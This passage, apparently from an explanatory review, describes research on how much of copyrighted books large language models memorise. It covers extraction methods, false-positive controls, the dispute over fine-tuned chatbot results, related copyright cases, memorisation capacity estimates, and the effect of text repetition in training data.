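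For this book at least, the result removes a doubt about the coverage figures by showing that the memorised pieces connect. But the case is extreme. The researchers picked the model and book for their unusually high extraction probabilities, and they say most of the other books they tested are not like this. The score also cannot be compared directly with the 95.8 per cent recall for the same book on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because recall leaves out every matching block of fewer than 100 words, and the people testing Claude could not control how the software chose each token.

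### Counting near-verbatim copies

All the coverage figures include only exact matches of 50 tokens. If the book has "money—that" and the model is nearly certain to write "money— that", with one extra space, the passage doesn't count. Such near misses are hard to count because, for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to change at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix. A researcher could have the model write many continuations and count the close ones, but would need about 100,000 for a reliable estimate on a passage near the 0.1 per cent threshold.

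*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It also uses beam search, but it keeps track of probabilities instead of looking for one best text. At each step, the program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with the model's 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the fiftieth token, it keeps all 800. It then adds up the probabilities of those that differ from the real suffix by at most five edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The total is a lower bound, because any close variant the search misses could only raise it. The search takes about as much computation as having the model write 20 continuations.

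Given the start of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3 per cent chance of writing the rest exactly. Its chance of writing either an exact or a near-verbatim version was at least 71.6 per cent. The older and still common test takes the most likely token at every step and checks for an exact match. It would have missed this memorisation, because the text produced that way differs slightly from the book.

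The gap grows with model size. On *The Great Gatsby*, the near-verbatim method found 240 extractable passages in Llama 2 7B, 535 in the 13B version and 4,324 in the 70B version. An exact test with the same 0.1 per cent threshold would have missed 1,606 of the 4,324, and 1,289 of those (80.3 per cent) had an exact extraction probability of zero. The researchers restricted the model to its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a passage's exact probability is zero if any of its tokens falls outside the 40, however likely the others are. The passages that the exact test missed were often easy to extract in near-verbatim form, with an average probability of 8.6 per cent and a maximum of 86.3 per cent.

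The differences were mostly in spelling and punctuation, with some small changes in syntax. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on several editions of the novel, though they might also have picked up ordinary variation in written English.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Wikipedia articles from its training data. The older test extracted 0.61 per cent of the passages. Calculating exact extraction probabilities raised this to 1.42 per cent, and allowing near-verbatim matches raised it to 2.57 per cent, about four times the original figure.

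Coverage of the 200 books would probably also be higher if it included near-verbatim matches. Exact matching already covered 71.8 per cent of *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 70B, so many of the additional passages would probably lie close to text it had found. Higher coverage therefore wouldn't imply that the models had memorised the obscure books.

### The spread across 200 books

Cooper and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 books at random. They picked the other 100 by hand, including books by the authors suing Meta, popular titles they thought models might have memorised, and some obscure ones. Famous books therefore make up a much larger share of the sample than of Books3 as a whole, and the share of heavily memorised books is almost certainly higher in the sample too.

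The following table groups the 200 books by their coverage on Llama 3.1 70B, again at the 0.1 per cent threshold.

| Coverage | Number of books | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 per cent | 126 | *Sandman Slim*, *The Goldfinch*, *The Duchess War* |
| 2 to 10 per cent | 33 | *Gone Girl*, *Twilight*, *The Handmaid's Tale* |
| 10 to 50 per cent | 26 | *Beloved*, *The Hunger Games*, *The Alchemist* |
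| Over 50 per cent | 15 | *Ulysses*, *The Hobbit*, *Winnie the Pooh* |

The fifteen books in the last group include all four Harry Potter novels in the sample, *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Waiting for Godot*. On Llama 1 65B, only five books pass 50 per cent: *The Great Gatsby*, *On Liberty*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Frankenstein* and *1984*. The first four are in the public domain in the United States. On Llama 3.1, modern copyrighted novels also pass 50 per cent.

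The ranking resembles the results for commercial chatbots. The four books that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost in full have coverage above 80 per cent on Llama 3.1 70B, while *The Duchess War*, which failed the opening test on every chatbot, has coverage of 0.09 per cent. Two companies' models therefore memorised many of the same books. The comparison is not entirely independent, however, because the chatbot researchers picked most of their thirteen books from those that Llama had memorised heavily.

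When a book's coverage is low, the memorised text is often something that also appears elsewhere, such as a copyright notice or a well-known quotation. *Embraced*, a Christian devotional by Lysa TerKeurst, has 6.0 per cent coverage on Llama 3.1 70B and 2.9 per cent even on Phi 4, probably because it quotes the Bible.

Low coverage can also result from the short prompt. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* with a 50-token prefix but nearly 80 per cent with an 800-token prefix, so it had memorised most of the novel even though the shorter prompt drew out little of it. Coverage of some of the 33 books between 2 and 10 per cent might rise in the same way. But longer prompts made little difference for Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her*, which has 1.2 per cent coverage with the usual prefix. The researchers tried longer prefixes on only four books from Books3, because these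 tests take much more computing time, so it is unclear how many of the other 196 resemble *Beloved*.

Nearly all the books above 10 per cent are classics, bestsellers or the work of a very well-known author, but some famous books have little coverage. On Llama 3.1 70B, coverage is 2.7 per cent for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, 1.2 per cent for *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* and 0.5 per cent for *A Little Life*. Coverage can also vary between books by one author. On the same model, it is 14.3 per cent for Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* and zero for his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

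## How can memorisation be told from coincidence?

A match between a chatbot's output and a book doesn't by itself prove memorisation, because the model may have predicted ordinary phrases or copied them from its prompt. To measure how often this happens, researchers run negative controls, repeating the test on text the model cannot have memorised. Any matches there are false positives, and if there are many, the test's results on real training data are unreliable too.

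### Changing the book or the model

One negative control is to test the same model on a book published after it was trained, as Cooper and colleagues did with the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Only the book's copyright notice passed their threshold of 0.1 per cent, and many other books contain almost the same notice.

Researchers can also test the same book on a model that did not train on it. Cooper and colleagues took Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which is in Books3, and compared Llama 3.1 70B with Microsoft's Phi 4. As they lengthened the prefix in steps from 25 to 800 tokens, most of the book became extractable from Llama, although some long stretches never did. Phi 4 could complete text in only four small areas of the book, including one with a passage from the King James Bible and another with a quotation from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic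 convention. Phi 4 had very probably learned these two passages from other sources.

A long enough match shows that the passage, or a near-duplicate of it, was in the training data. As with the famous quotations from *Beloved*, it doesn't show that the rest of the book was there too. To show that a model was trained on a whole book, a researcher needs matches from many parts of it, including passages that nobody quotes.

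### How long a match has to be

Short matches produce many more false positives. For *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, the researchers used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in those data, and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the data end. They gave the model a 50-token prefix each time. When it had to complete only the next 10 tokens, it did so exactly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, which they calculated from the newer articles, was 1.84 per cent:

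1.84 ÷ 7.54 = 24 per cent

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be due to predictable text. When the model had to complete 50 tokens, the two rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single match, which turned out to be in the training data.

The researchers turn this comparison into a rule by ranking each passage against the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

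If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5 per cent. A researcher who accepts a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would count the passage as memorised, but one who accepts only 0.1 per cent would not. The rule depends on controls that resemble the passage in every way except that the model has not trained on them.

Short completions produce more matches than long ones, but each match is weaker evidence of memorisation. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, the researchers could attribute 2.64 per cent of the 50-token completions to memorisation, but only 1.06 per cent of the 10-token ones.

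The same comparison exposes methods in which the prompt, rather than the model's memory, can produce the output. Other researchers had used software to search for prompts that make a model output a chosen sentence, and they counted the sentence as memorised if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. On Llama 2 13B, the software finds such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." It also finds one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model cannot have memorised because it was trained long before then.

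Tests for memorised maths problems can also produce exact matches by coincidence. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) describes tests in which a model receives the first part of a problem and must complete the rest. When the prompt contained 80 per cent of the problem, models gave an exact completion for 8.6 per cent of problems they could not have seen. There were only 60 such problems, so the rate is approximate. The paper recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete.

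### How improbable memorised text can be

With 50 tokens to complete, false positives are so rare that the 0.1 per cent threshold is stricter than it needs to be. To find a more accurate one, *Extractable Memorization* pairs four books in Books3 with newer books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1 was trained. It pairs *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example. The highest score of any passage in the newer book becomes the threshold for the older one. Collins's new novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so the paper first removes quotations that the training data probably contained.

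The resulting thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B lie between one in 10²⁷ and one in 10²¹, compared with one in 1,000 before. By this standard, the model has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage beat the control.

Each threshold depends on the highest score in a single newer book, so it could be too low. The highest-scoring passage in *Great Big Beautiful Life* scored about one in 10¹⁶, though with longer prefixes. Even if the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* is raised to that level, 55.6 per cent of the novel still passes.

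Nobody could extract most of this text by asking for it repeatedly. If a passage has a one in 10²¹ chance of appearing on each attempt, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, and 18.7 per cent in near-verbatim form. The researchers propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it beats a matched control and someone could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts.

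### The dispute over fine-tuned chatbots

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Xinyue Liu, Niloofar Mireshghallah, Jane Ginsburg and Tuhin Chakrabarty, gives far larger figures for commercial models. It reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The longest unbroken passage was over 460 words. They tested 81 books and left each one out of the fine-tuning data when testing the model on it, so any memorised text had to come from the model's earlier training.

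They measured the share of a book that a model reproduced as follows:

1. They split the book into excerpts, typically of 300 to 500 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words.
2. They had the fine-tuned model write a passage from each summary, 100 times over.
3. A program marked every run of five or more words that appeared both in an output and anywhere in the book.
4. It then removed the marks from phrases of five or more words that were also in the prompt, and discarded any remaining run shorter than five words.
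5. The score is the percentage of the book's words that still had a mark from at least one output.

Liu and colleagues call this measure "book memorization coverage". "Five-word score" is a clearer name because it distinguishes the measure from the coverage figures for open-weight models, which count only 50-token matches.

Cooper, who also worked on the open-weight tests and the whole-book tests of chatbots, published a critique in September 2026. A main objection is that a five-word match is too short to rule out coincidence. If a novel contains the phrase "two cups on the table", a model writing about someone making tea could easily produce it by chance. If the phrase occurs six times in the novel, one match marks all six places. The model also has many chances to produce a match, because its outputs for each book total about 100 times the book's length. In 24 of the 243 pairings of book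 and model, the score was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

In the version of their paper posted on 6 November, Liu and colleagues estimate how much chance contributes to the scores. Pairs of unrelated books scored 0.90 per cent on average when compared directly, and a book compared with a model's outputs for an unrelated book averaged 11.10 per cent. The fine-tuned models averaged 35.24 per cent on books by the author whose other works they had been trained on, and 48.54 per cent on books by other authors. Chance therefore accounts for a substantial part of a middling score, but it can't explain a score of 85 per cent.

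Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries may give away the wording. Suppose a novel contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and their decision to go down to the marsh. A model could write the original eight words by rearranging the summary. The program would count them as memorised, because no five-word phrase appears in both the summary and the output. Liu and colleagues' own figures show that the summaries contained, on average, 57 per cent of an excerpt's proper nouns and about a fifth of its other significant words.

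In the November version, Liu and colleagues tested whether more revealing summaries led to more copying. Across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, they found almost no correlation between a summary's similarity to the original and the longest match in the model's outputs. But this test considers only the longest match, while Cooper's objection concerns the short ones. The estimate of 11.10 per cent doesn't answer that objection either, because the model wrote those outputs from summaries of a different book, which could not have revealed the wording of the book being scored.

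### What the other experiments add

Liu and colleagues' main evidence that the text comes from earlier training is that models fine-tuned on one author also reproduce text by others. They fine-tuned models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors, including *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Twilight*, whose text Murakami's novels cannot have supplied. Cooper points out, however, that the prompt still contained a detailed summary of the book under test, so the experiment doesn't rule out that wording leaked from the summary.

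They also fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories and got much lower scores. They argue that the task of expanding a summary therefore can't explain the high scores on its own. They describe the extraction in this experiment as "near-zero", but GPT-4o scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper objects that they can't treat this figure as almost nothing in a control when it would count as nearly a fifth of a book in the main results. GPT-4o had scored 6.3 per cent on this novel before any fine-tuning, so its score tripled, but its longest match stayed at 18 words.

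After the same synthetic fine-tuning, the other two models, Gemini and DeepSeek, scored 28.2 and 20.3 per cent, and their longest matches were 64 and 90 words. Those matches are long enough to be real memorisation, so the scores probably did not come entirely from false positives. In the November abstract, Liu and colleagues claim only that synthetic text leads to much less extraction.

The researchers also found that the three models' scores for individual books were closely correlated, and that the models reproduced many of the same words. They attribute this to shared training data, which is plausible. But all three models received the same summaries, so any wording from the books that leaked into the summaries would also make the models' outputs match the books in the same places.

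Running the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were trained would measure chance and leakage together, whereas the unrelated books in the November version measure only chance. Until someone runs this fuller control, the 85 to 90 per cent remains an uncertain estimate of how much the models have memorised. It is also a poor guide to what a reader could obtain, because the matches are scattered through other text and may be out of order, so reassembling them requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500.

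The long passages are much better evidence. Cooper accepts them as genuine memorisation, because a model could not plausibly reconstruct 200 consecutive words from a summary. DeepSeek once reproduced over 400 words of Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*. Leaked wording is also a hard way to explain matches with parts of a book that the prompt did not summarise. These made up 39.9 per cent of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1 per cent of Gemini's and 14.3 per cent of DeepSeek's.

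Even long passages don't prove that a developer trained on the whole book. Liu and colleagues searched two web datasets of about four trillion tokens each for the longest passages they had extracted. Ignoring differences in capital letters and punctuation, they found about 87 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words. The other 13 per cent are better evidence of training on complete books, especially since 80 of the 81 titles are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. But the companies may have trained on web pages that neither dataset contains.

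### Why the standard matters in court

Cooper wrote the critique after people involved in current or possible copyright suits asked about citing the paper. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case that the German music rights society GEMA had brought over nine song lyrics. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by chance, and held that the model itself contained copies. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the lower court has since reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno.

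Two US rulings in June 2025 considered whether training on books is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic found that training was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not. The parties later settled. Meta won Kadrey v. Meta, where the record contained no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026. A related case against Meta goes to trial on 3 May 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026).

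US courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of a book it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to say yes only if the book is easy to extract, though they find that result unsatisfying as policy. Under that test, extracting a nearly complete novel with a short prompt would be strong evidence. Scattered five-word matches would count for little, and so would a passage that appears once in 10²¹ attempts, even if the model has memorised it.

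## How does a model have room for whole books?

A novel takes up very little of a large language model's memorisation capacity, which is the number of bits of information about its training data that the model can hold. By the best-known estimate of this capacity, a model with 70 billion weights could hold the exact wording of several hundred thousand novels, although it trains on far more text than that.

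### Why predictable text costs fewer bits

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and three bits settle a choice among eight. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, recording that token takes

cost = −log₂ p bits

To hold a book, a model that has learned ordinary English only has to store what it could not have predicted. A token with a probability of 50 per cent takes 1 bit to record, one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and one with a probability of 99 per cent takes almost nothing. If a sentence in a novel begins "She poured the tea into the", recording "cup" as the next word may take only a bit or two, while "umbrella" may take fifteen.

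A language model needs fewer bits to encode the later pages of a text when it has the earlier ones as context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured this on web pages with four language models. The number of bits per character kept falling as the preceding text got longer, up to about 10,000 characters. The number of bits also depends on the kind of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) found that children's stories need fewer bits per token than other fiction, and that modern poetry needs more.

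Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, say a model has memorised something about a text if it can encode the text in fewer bits than a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language. If a 50-token passage takes 150 bits with the reference model and 10 bits with the model under test, the tested model has memorised 140 bits about that passage. At 10 bits, the tested model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the passage exactly, almost the same as the 0.1 per cent threshold in the tests of open-weight models.

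### Filling a model with random strings

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues used data with no patterns, so that a model could learn it only by memorising it. They made strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a set of 2,048. A token takes 11 bits to store, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so a string takes 704 bits. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on larger and larger sets of strings and added up the bits that each model had memorised.

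The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took its maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters, or weights, reached about 25.1 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. This is 3.65 bits per parameter, close to the paper's overall estimate of 3.6. Each parameter was a 16-bit number, and switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

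Once random data exceed a model's capacity, the model has to store less about each string on average. With real text, it can also learn patterns that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text, models trained on very little data could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models got worse at predicting new text as the data approached their capacity, then rapidly improved once the data exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model without room for each text separately has to rely on the shared patterns.

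Models trained on the largest datasets completed training sequences no more often than sequences they had not trained on, so their few completions were not evidence of memorisation.

### Estimates from stored facts

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives a lower estimate of how much a model can store. The researchers trained models on invented biographies that stated each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in varied wording. The facts about one person amount to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

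Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this is not word-for-word memorisation. A model passes their test if it has stored the right birthday, whatever the wording of the biography. Their 2 bits therefore measure something different from the 3.6 bits for random strings.

The newest estimate is close to theirs. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, with up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact. Counting every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest datasets. They argue that real capacity may be much higher, because earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their models too little. But for this claim they don't count the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary, which made up 99 per cent of the parameters in their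 largest experiment.

Other set-ups give lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small models learning random labels and found about 0.785 bits per parameter.

Extra computation doesn't seem to add storage capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeats the biography test on models that run the same layers several times. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), rerunning the layers did not increase the number of bits stored per parameter.

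### How many novels would fit

A novel of 100,000 tokens has about 75,000 words, slightly fewer than the first Harry Potter book. If a good model needs 3 bits per token, then for a model with 70 billion parameters:

capacity = 70 billion × 3.6 = 252 billion bits

one novel = 100,000 × 3 = 300,000 bits

252 billion ÷ 300,000 = 840,000 novels

This assumes that the figure of 3.6 bits measured on tiny models holds for a model of this size, and that the model uses its whole capacity for novels. It also assumes that the model already knows enough English to predict a new novel at 3 bits per token, though that knowledge takes up capacity too.

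Three bits per token is realistic. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, needed 0.675 bits per byte on Books3. A byte is about one character of English, and a token averages four to five characters, which gives 2.7 to 3.4 bits per token. Zhong and colleagues got a higher figure for short stories from Reddit, equivalent to 3.7 bits per token, perhaps partly because a short story has less preceding text to predict from. At 3.7 bits, the model would have room for about 680,000 novels.

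Books3 would also fit. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), which documents a large public training dataset, lists 196,640 documents in Books3. At 300,000 bits each, they would need 59 billion bits, or 23 per cent of the model's capacity. Their actual size is about 101 gibibytes, which at Chinchilla's 0.675 bits per byte would need 73 billion bits, or 29 per cent.

The full training data would not fit in the model. Morris and colleagues note that Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, that is 45 trillion bits, about 180 times what a 70-billion-parameter model could hold.

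The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates. The results are only a rough guide, because most of these estimates measure stored facts or labels rather than wording.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Novels in a 70-billion-parameter model | Capacity needed for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 840,000 | 180 times |
| Basareh and colleagues, random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 | 476,000 to 511,000 | 290 to 320 times |
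| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts met 1,000 times | 2 | 467,000 | 320 times |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts met 100 times | 1 | 233,000 | 640 times |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 183,000 | 820 times |

By the lowest estimate, a model has room for nearly as many novels as there are documents in Books3, but even by the highest it could not hold anywhere near all of its training data.

### Who gets the space

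Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised all of *1984*. If the model divided its 252 billion bits evenly among 15 trillion training tokens, each token would get about 0.017 bits. A novel would get about 1,700 of the 300,000 bits it needs, too few for the model to recite even a page. The model must therefore hold far more information about some texts than about others.

A model doesn't have the capacity to memorise all its training data, but it has ample room for a small number of books. A thousand famous novels would need 300 million bits, about 0.12 per cent of the estimated capacity. Whether the model memorises a particular book depends on how training determines what is stored.

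Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare how a model allocates its capacity to packing a knapsack in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. Training lowers the model's average prediction error over all its data. An ideal model of limited capacity would therefore use each bit where it reduces that error most, and might use none on some texts.

One experiment trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. With the mix held fixed, the share of biographies memorised jumped from almost none to most once models passed a certain size. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

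Lack of room alone can't explain that failure. If each biography contains about 47 bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the 320,000 biographies would need about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 140 million bits. Web text was apparently a better use of that capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li found similar competition. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times in training. When every useful text began with a special marker, they stored half as much as they did without junk. Models of the same size were using more of their capacity for the marked texts.

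Spare capacity doesn't guarantee memorisation. Song and Ye trained small models on a kind of arithmetic that follows a simple rule. Some learned the rule straight away, even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training examples. Novels have regularities too, but no rule generates the exact wording of *1984*, so a model can reproduce the whole book only by storing the parts it can't predict from them.

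### From tiny models to commercial ones

The weakest step in the calculation is the jump in scale, because a 70-billion-parameter model is 3,500 times the size of the largest model in the random-string experiment. There is some evidence that the relationship still holds. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which the number of facts a model could store also grew in proportion to its size.

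Morris and colleagues checked models with up to 1.5 billion parameters more indirectly, by using capacity and dataset size to predict how well someone could tell whether a text had been in the training data. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, four of their six predictions were within three points of the result, and the other two were off by four and nine points.

These experiments also used an unrealistic amount of repetition. By the time the model with 6.86 million parameters was full, it had trained on each random string about 57,000 times. Capacity is therefore what a model can hold after extreme repetition, and a model that trains on a book only a few times may store much less of it. On the other hand, training does not find the best possible weights, so Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

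The sizes of commercial chatbots' models are also unknown. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate them from how many questions about obscure facts a model could answer, but the estimates can be off by a factor of about three in either direction. Li also found that stored knowledge depends more on a model's total parameters than on the number it uses for each token, which is much smaller in some designs. But the exact size hardly matters to whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had room for the books it recited. Four novels of 100,000 tokens each would need 1.2 million bits, a negligible share of the capacity of any model with billions of parameters.

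### What recitation leaves out

A model can hold a lot of information about a book without being able to recite it. Suppose training has reduced the number of bits the model needs to encode a 100,000-token novel from 3 per token to 1. The model now holds 200,000 of the novel's 300,000 bits, but its chance of reproducing a 50-token suffix exactly is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. To reach the 0.1 per cent threshold, it would have to hold about 140 of the suffix's 150 bits.

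In some experiments, Morris and colleagues could tell which texts a model had trained on, with a score of 97 out of 100, but could not extract any of them.

The 0.6 per cent of Books3 that Llama 3.1 70B reproduced on average is therefore a minimum estimate of what it retained. The model may hold some information about many of the other passages, but too little to reproduce them word for word.

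## Why are famous books memorised and obscure ones not?

Famous books are probably memorised mainly because their text is repeated in the training data. A dataset can contain the text of a famous novel many times, in whole copies, excerpts and quotations, but that of an obscure novel perhaps only once.

The Books3 file of *1984* contains the novel, an editor's foreword and other writing by George Orwell. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the novel and much of the other writing, but not the foreword. The model trained on the foreword every time it trained on that file, so the file alone can't explain why it memorised the rest. Orwell's words also appear in other editions and on many websites, while the foreword probably appears in far fewer places.

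### Early measurements

The best-known evidence on repetition comes from GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. Its developers trained it on the Pile, the public dataset that includes Books3. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, picked about 500,000 passages of different lengths, which occurred in the Pile anywhere from twice to about 900 times. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched those 50 exactly. Three things raised the share of passages that a model reproduced:

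- **Repeats.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. The version with 2.7 billion weights reproduced 53.6 per cent of those that occurred 100 times, when given 150 tokens of the preceding text.
- **Model size.** A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after a prompt of 450.

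All three relationships were log-linear, meaning multiplying the cause by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of percentage points. For instance, doubling a model's size adds about 6 points, whatever its original size.

The researchers deliberately sampled a lot of repeated text, so these percentages are far higher than the average for the whole dataset. To check that the larger models weren't just better at predicting English, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on different data. It completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

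Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models output training text without being prompted with it. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights and searched it for 100-character strings from the training data. On average, a string that occurred ten times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a string that occurred once. It would have appeared only ten times as often if the models had output strings in proportion to their frequency in the training data.

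Both groups also compared two models with 1.5 billion weights each, one trained on a web dataset called C4 and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. According to Kandpal and colleagues, the deduplicated model output about a twentieth as much training text when writing freely. Carlini and colleagues found a smaller difference when they prompted the models with training text. The deduplicated model reproduced 1.2 per cent of passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, compared with 3.6 per cent for the other model. Deduplication didn't help with passages that occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that it missed some repeats, for example because they weren't quite identical. A famous book is especially likely to have many slightly different copies.

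### Repeating passages on purpose

Text that recurs often on the web tends to be material such as software licences and lists of numbers. These are easier to predict than a novel, which might be why a model reproduces them. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to choose at random which texts to repeat.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, varied how often book passages appeared in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They took passages of 1,000 characters from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, and randomly assigned each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They removed web pages that already contained the passages. Then they inserted the same passages into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models on each.

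More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer copies. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion, so a book's share of the training data matters as well as the number of copies.

Passages inserted only a few times were almost undetectable in the smaller model. The researchers tested how well they could tell inserted passages from ones they had left out, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For passages from obscure books, in the 1-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple test scored 52 with one copy, 50 with four, 55 with 16, 73 with 64 and 99.9 with 256.

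*Hubble* also separates the effect of fame from that of repetition. Some passages came from books with more than 5,000 downloads and others from books with fewer than 100. Wei and colleagues expected the models to memorise the popular books better, because web pages discuss them more. But when the number of copies was equal, the smaller model memorised both kinds about equally well, and the larger one did only slightly better on the popular books. Discussion of a book therefore seems to affect memorisation much less than repetition of its text. However, the larger model had only 8 billion weights, and popularity might matter more in a much bigger one.

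Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (*Positional Fragility in LLMs*, 2025) repeated much longer excerpts, each 8,192 tokens or about twenty pages. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, of which 2 per cent came from Project Gutenberg. They divided the excerpts into groups of 500 and repeated each group a set number of times, from 1 to 128. They then gave each trained model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The table shows the longest continuation, in tokens, that each model reproduced exactly, with the number of excerpts for which it did so in brackets.

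| Model | 8 repeats | 16 repeats | 32 repeats | 64 repeats | 128 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | none | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3 billion weights | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion weights | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

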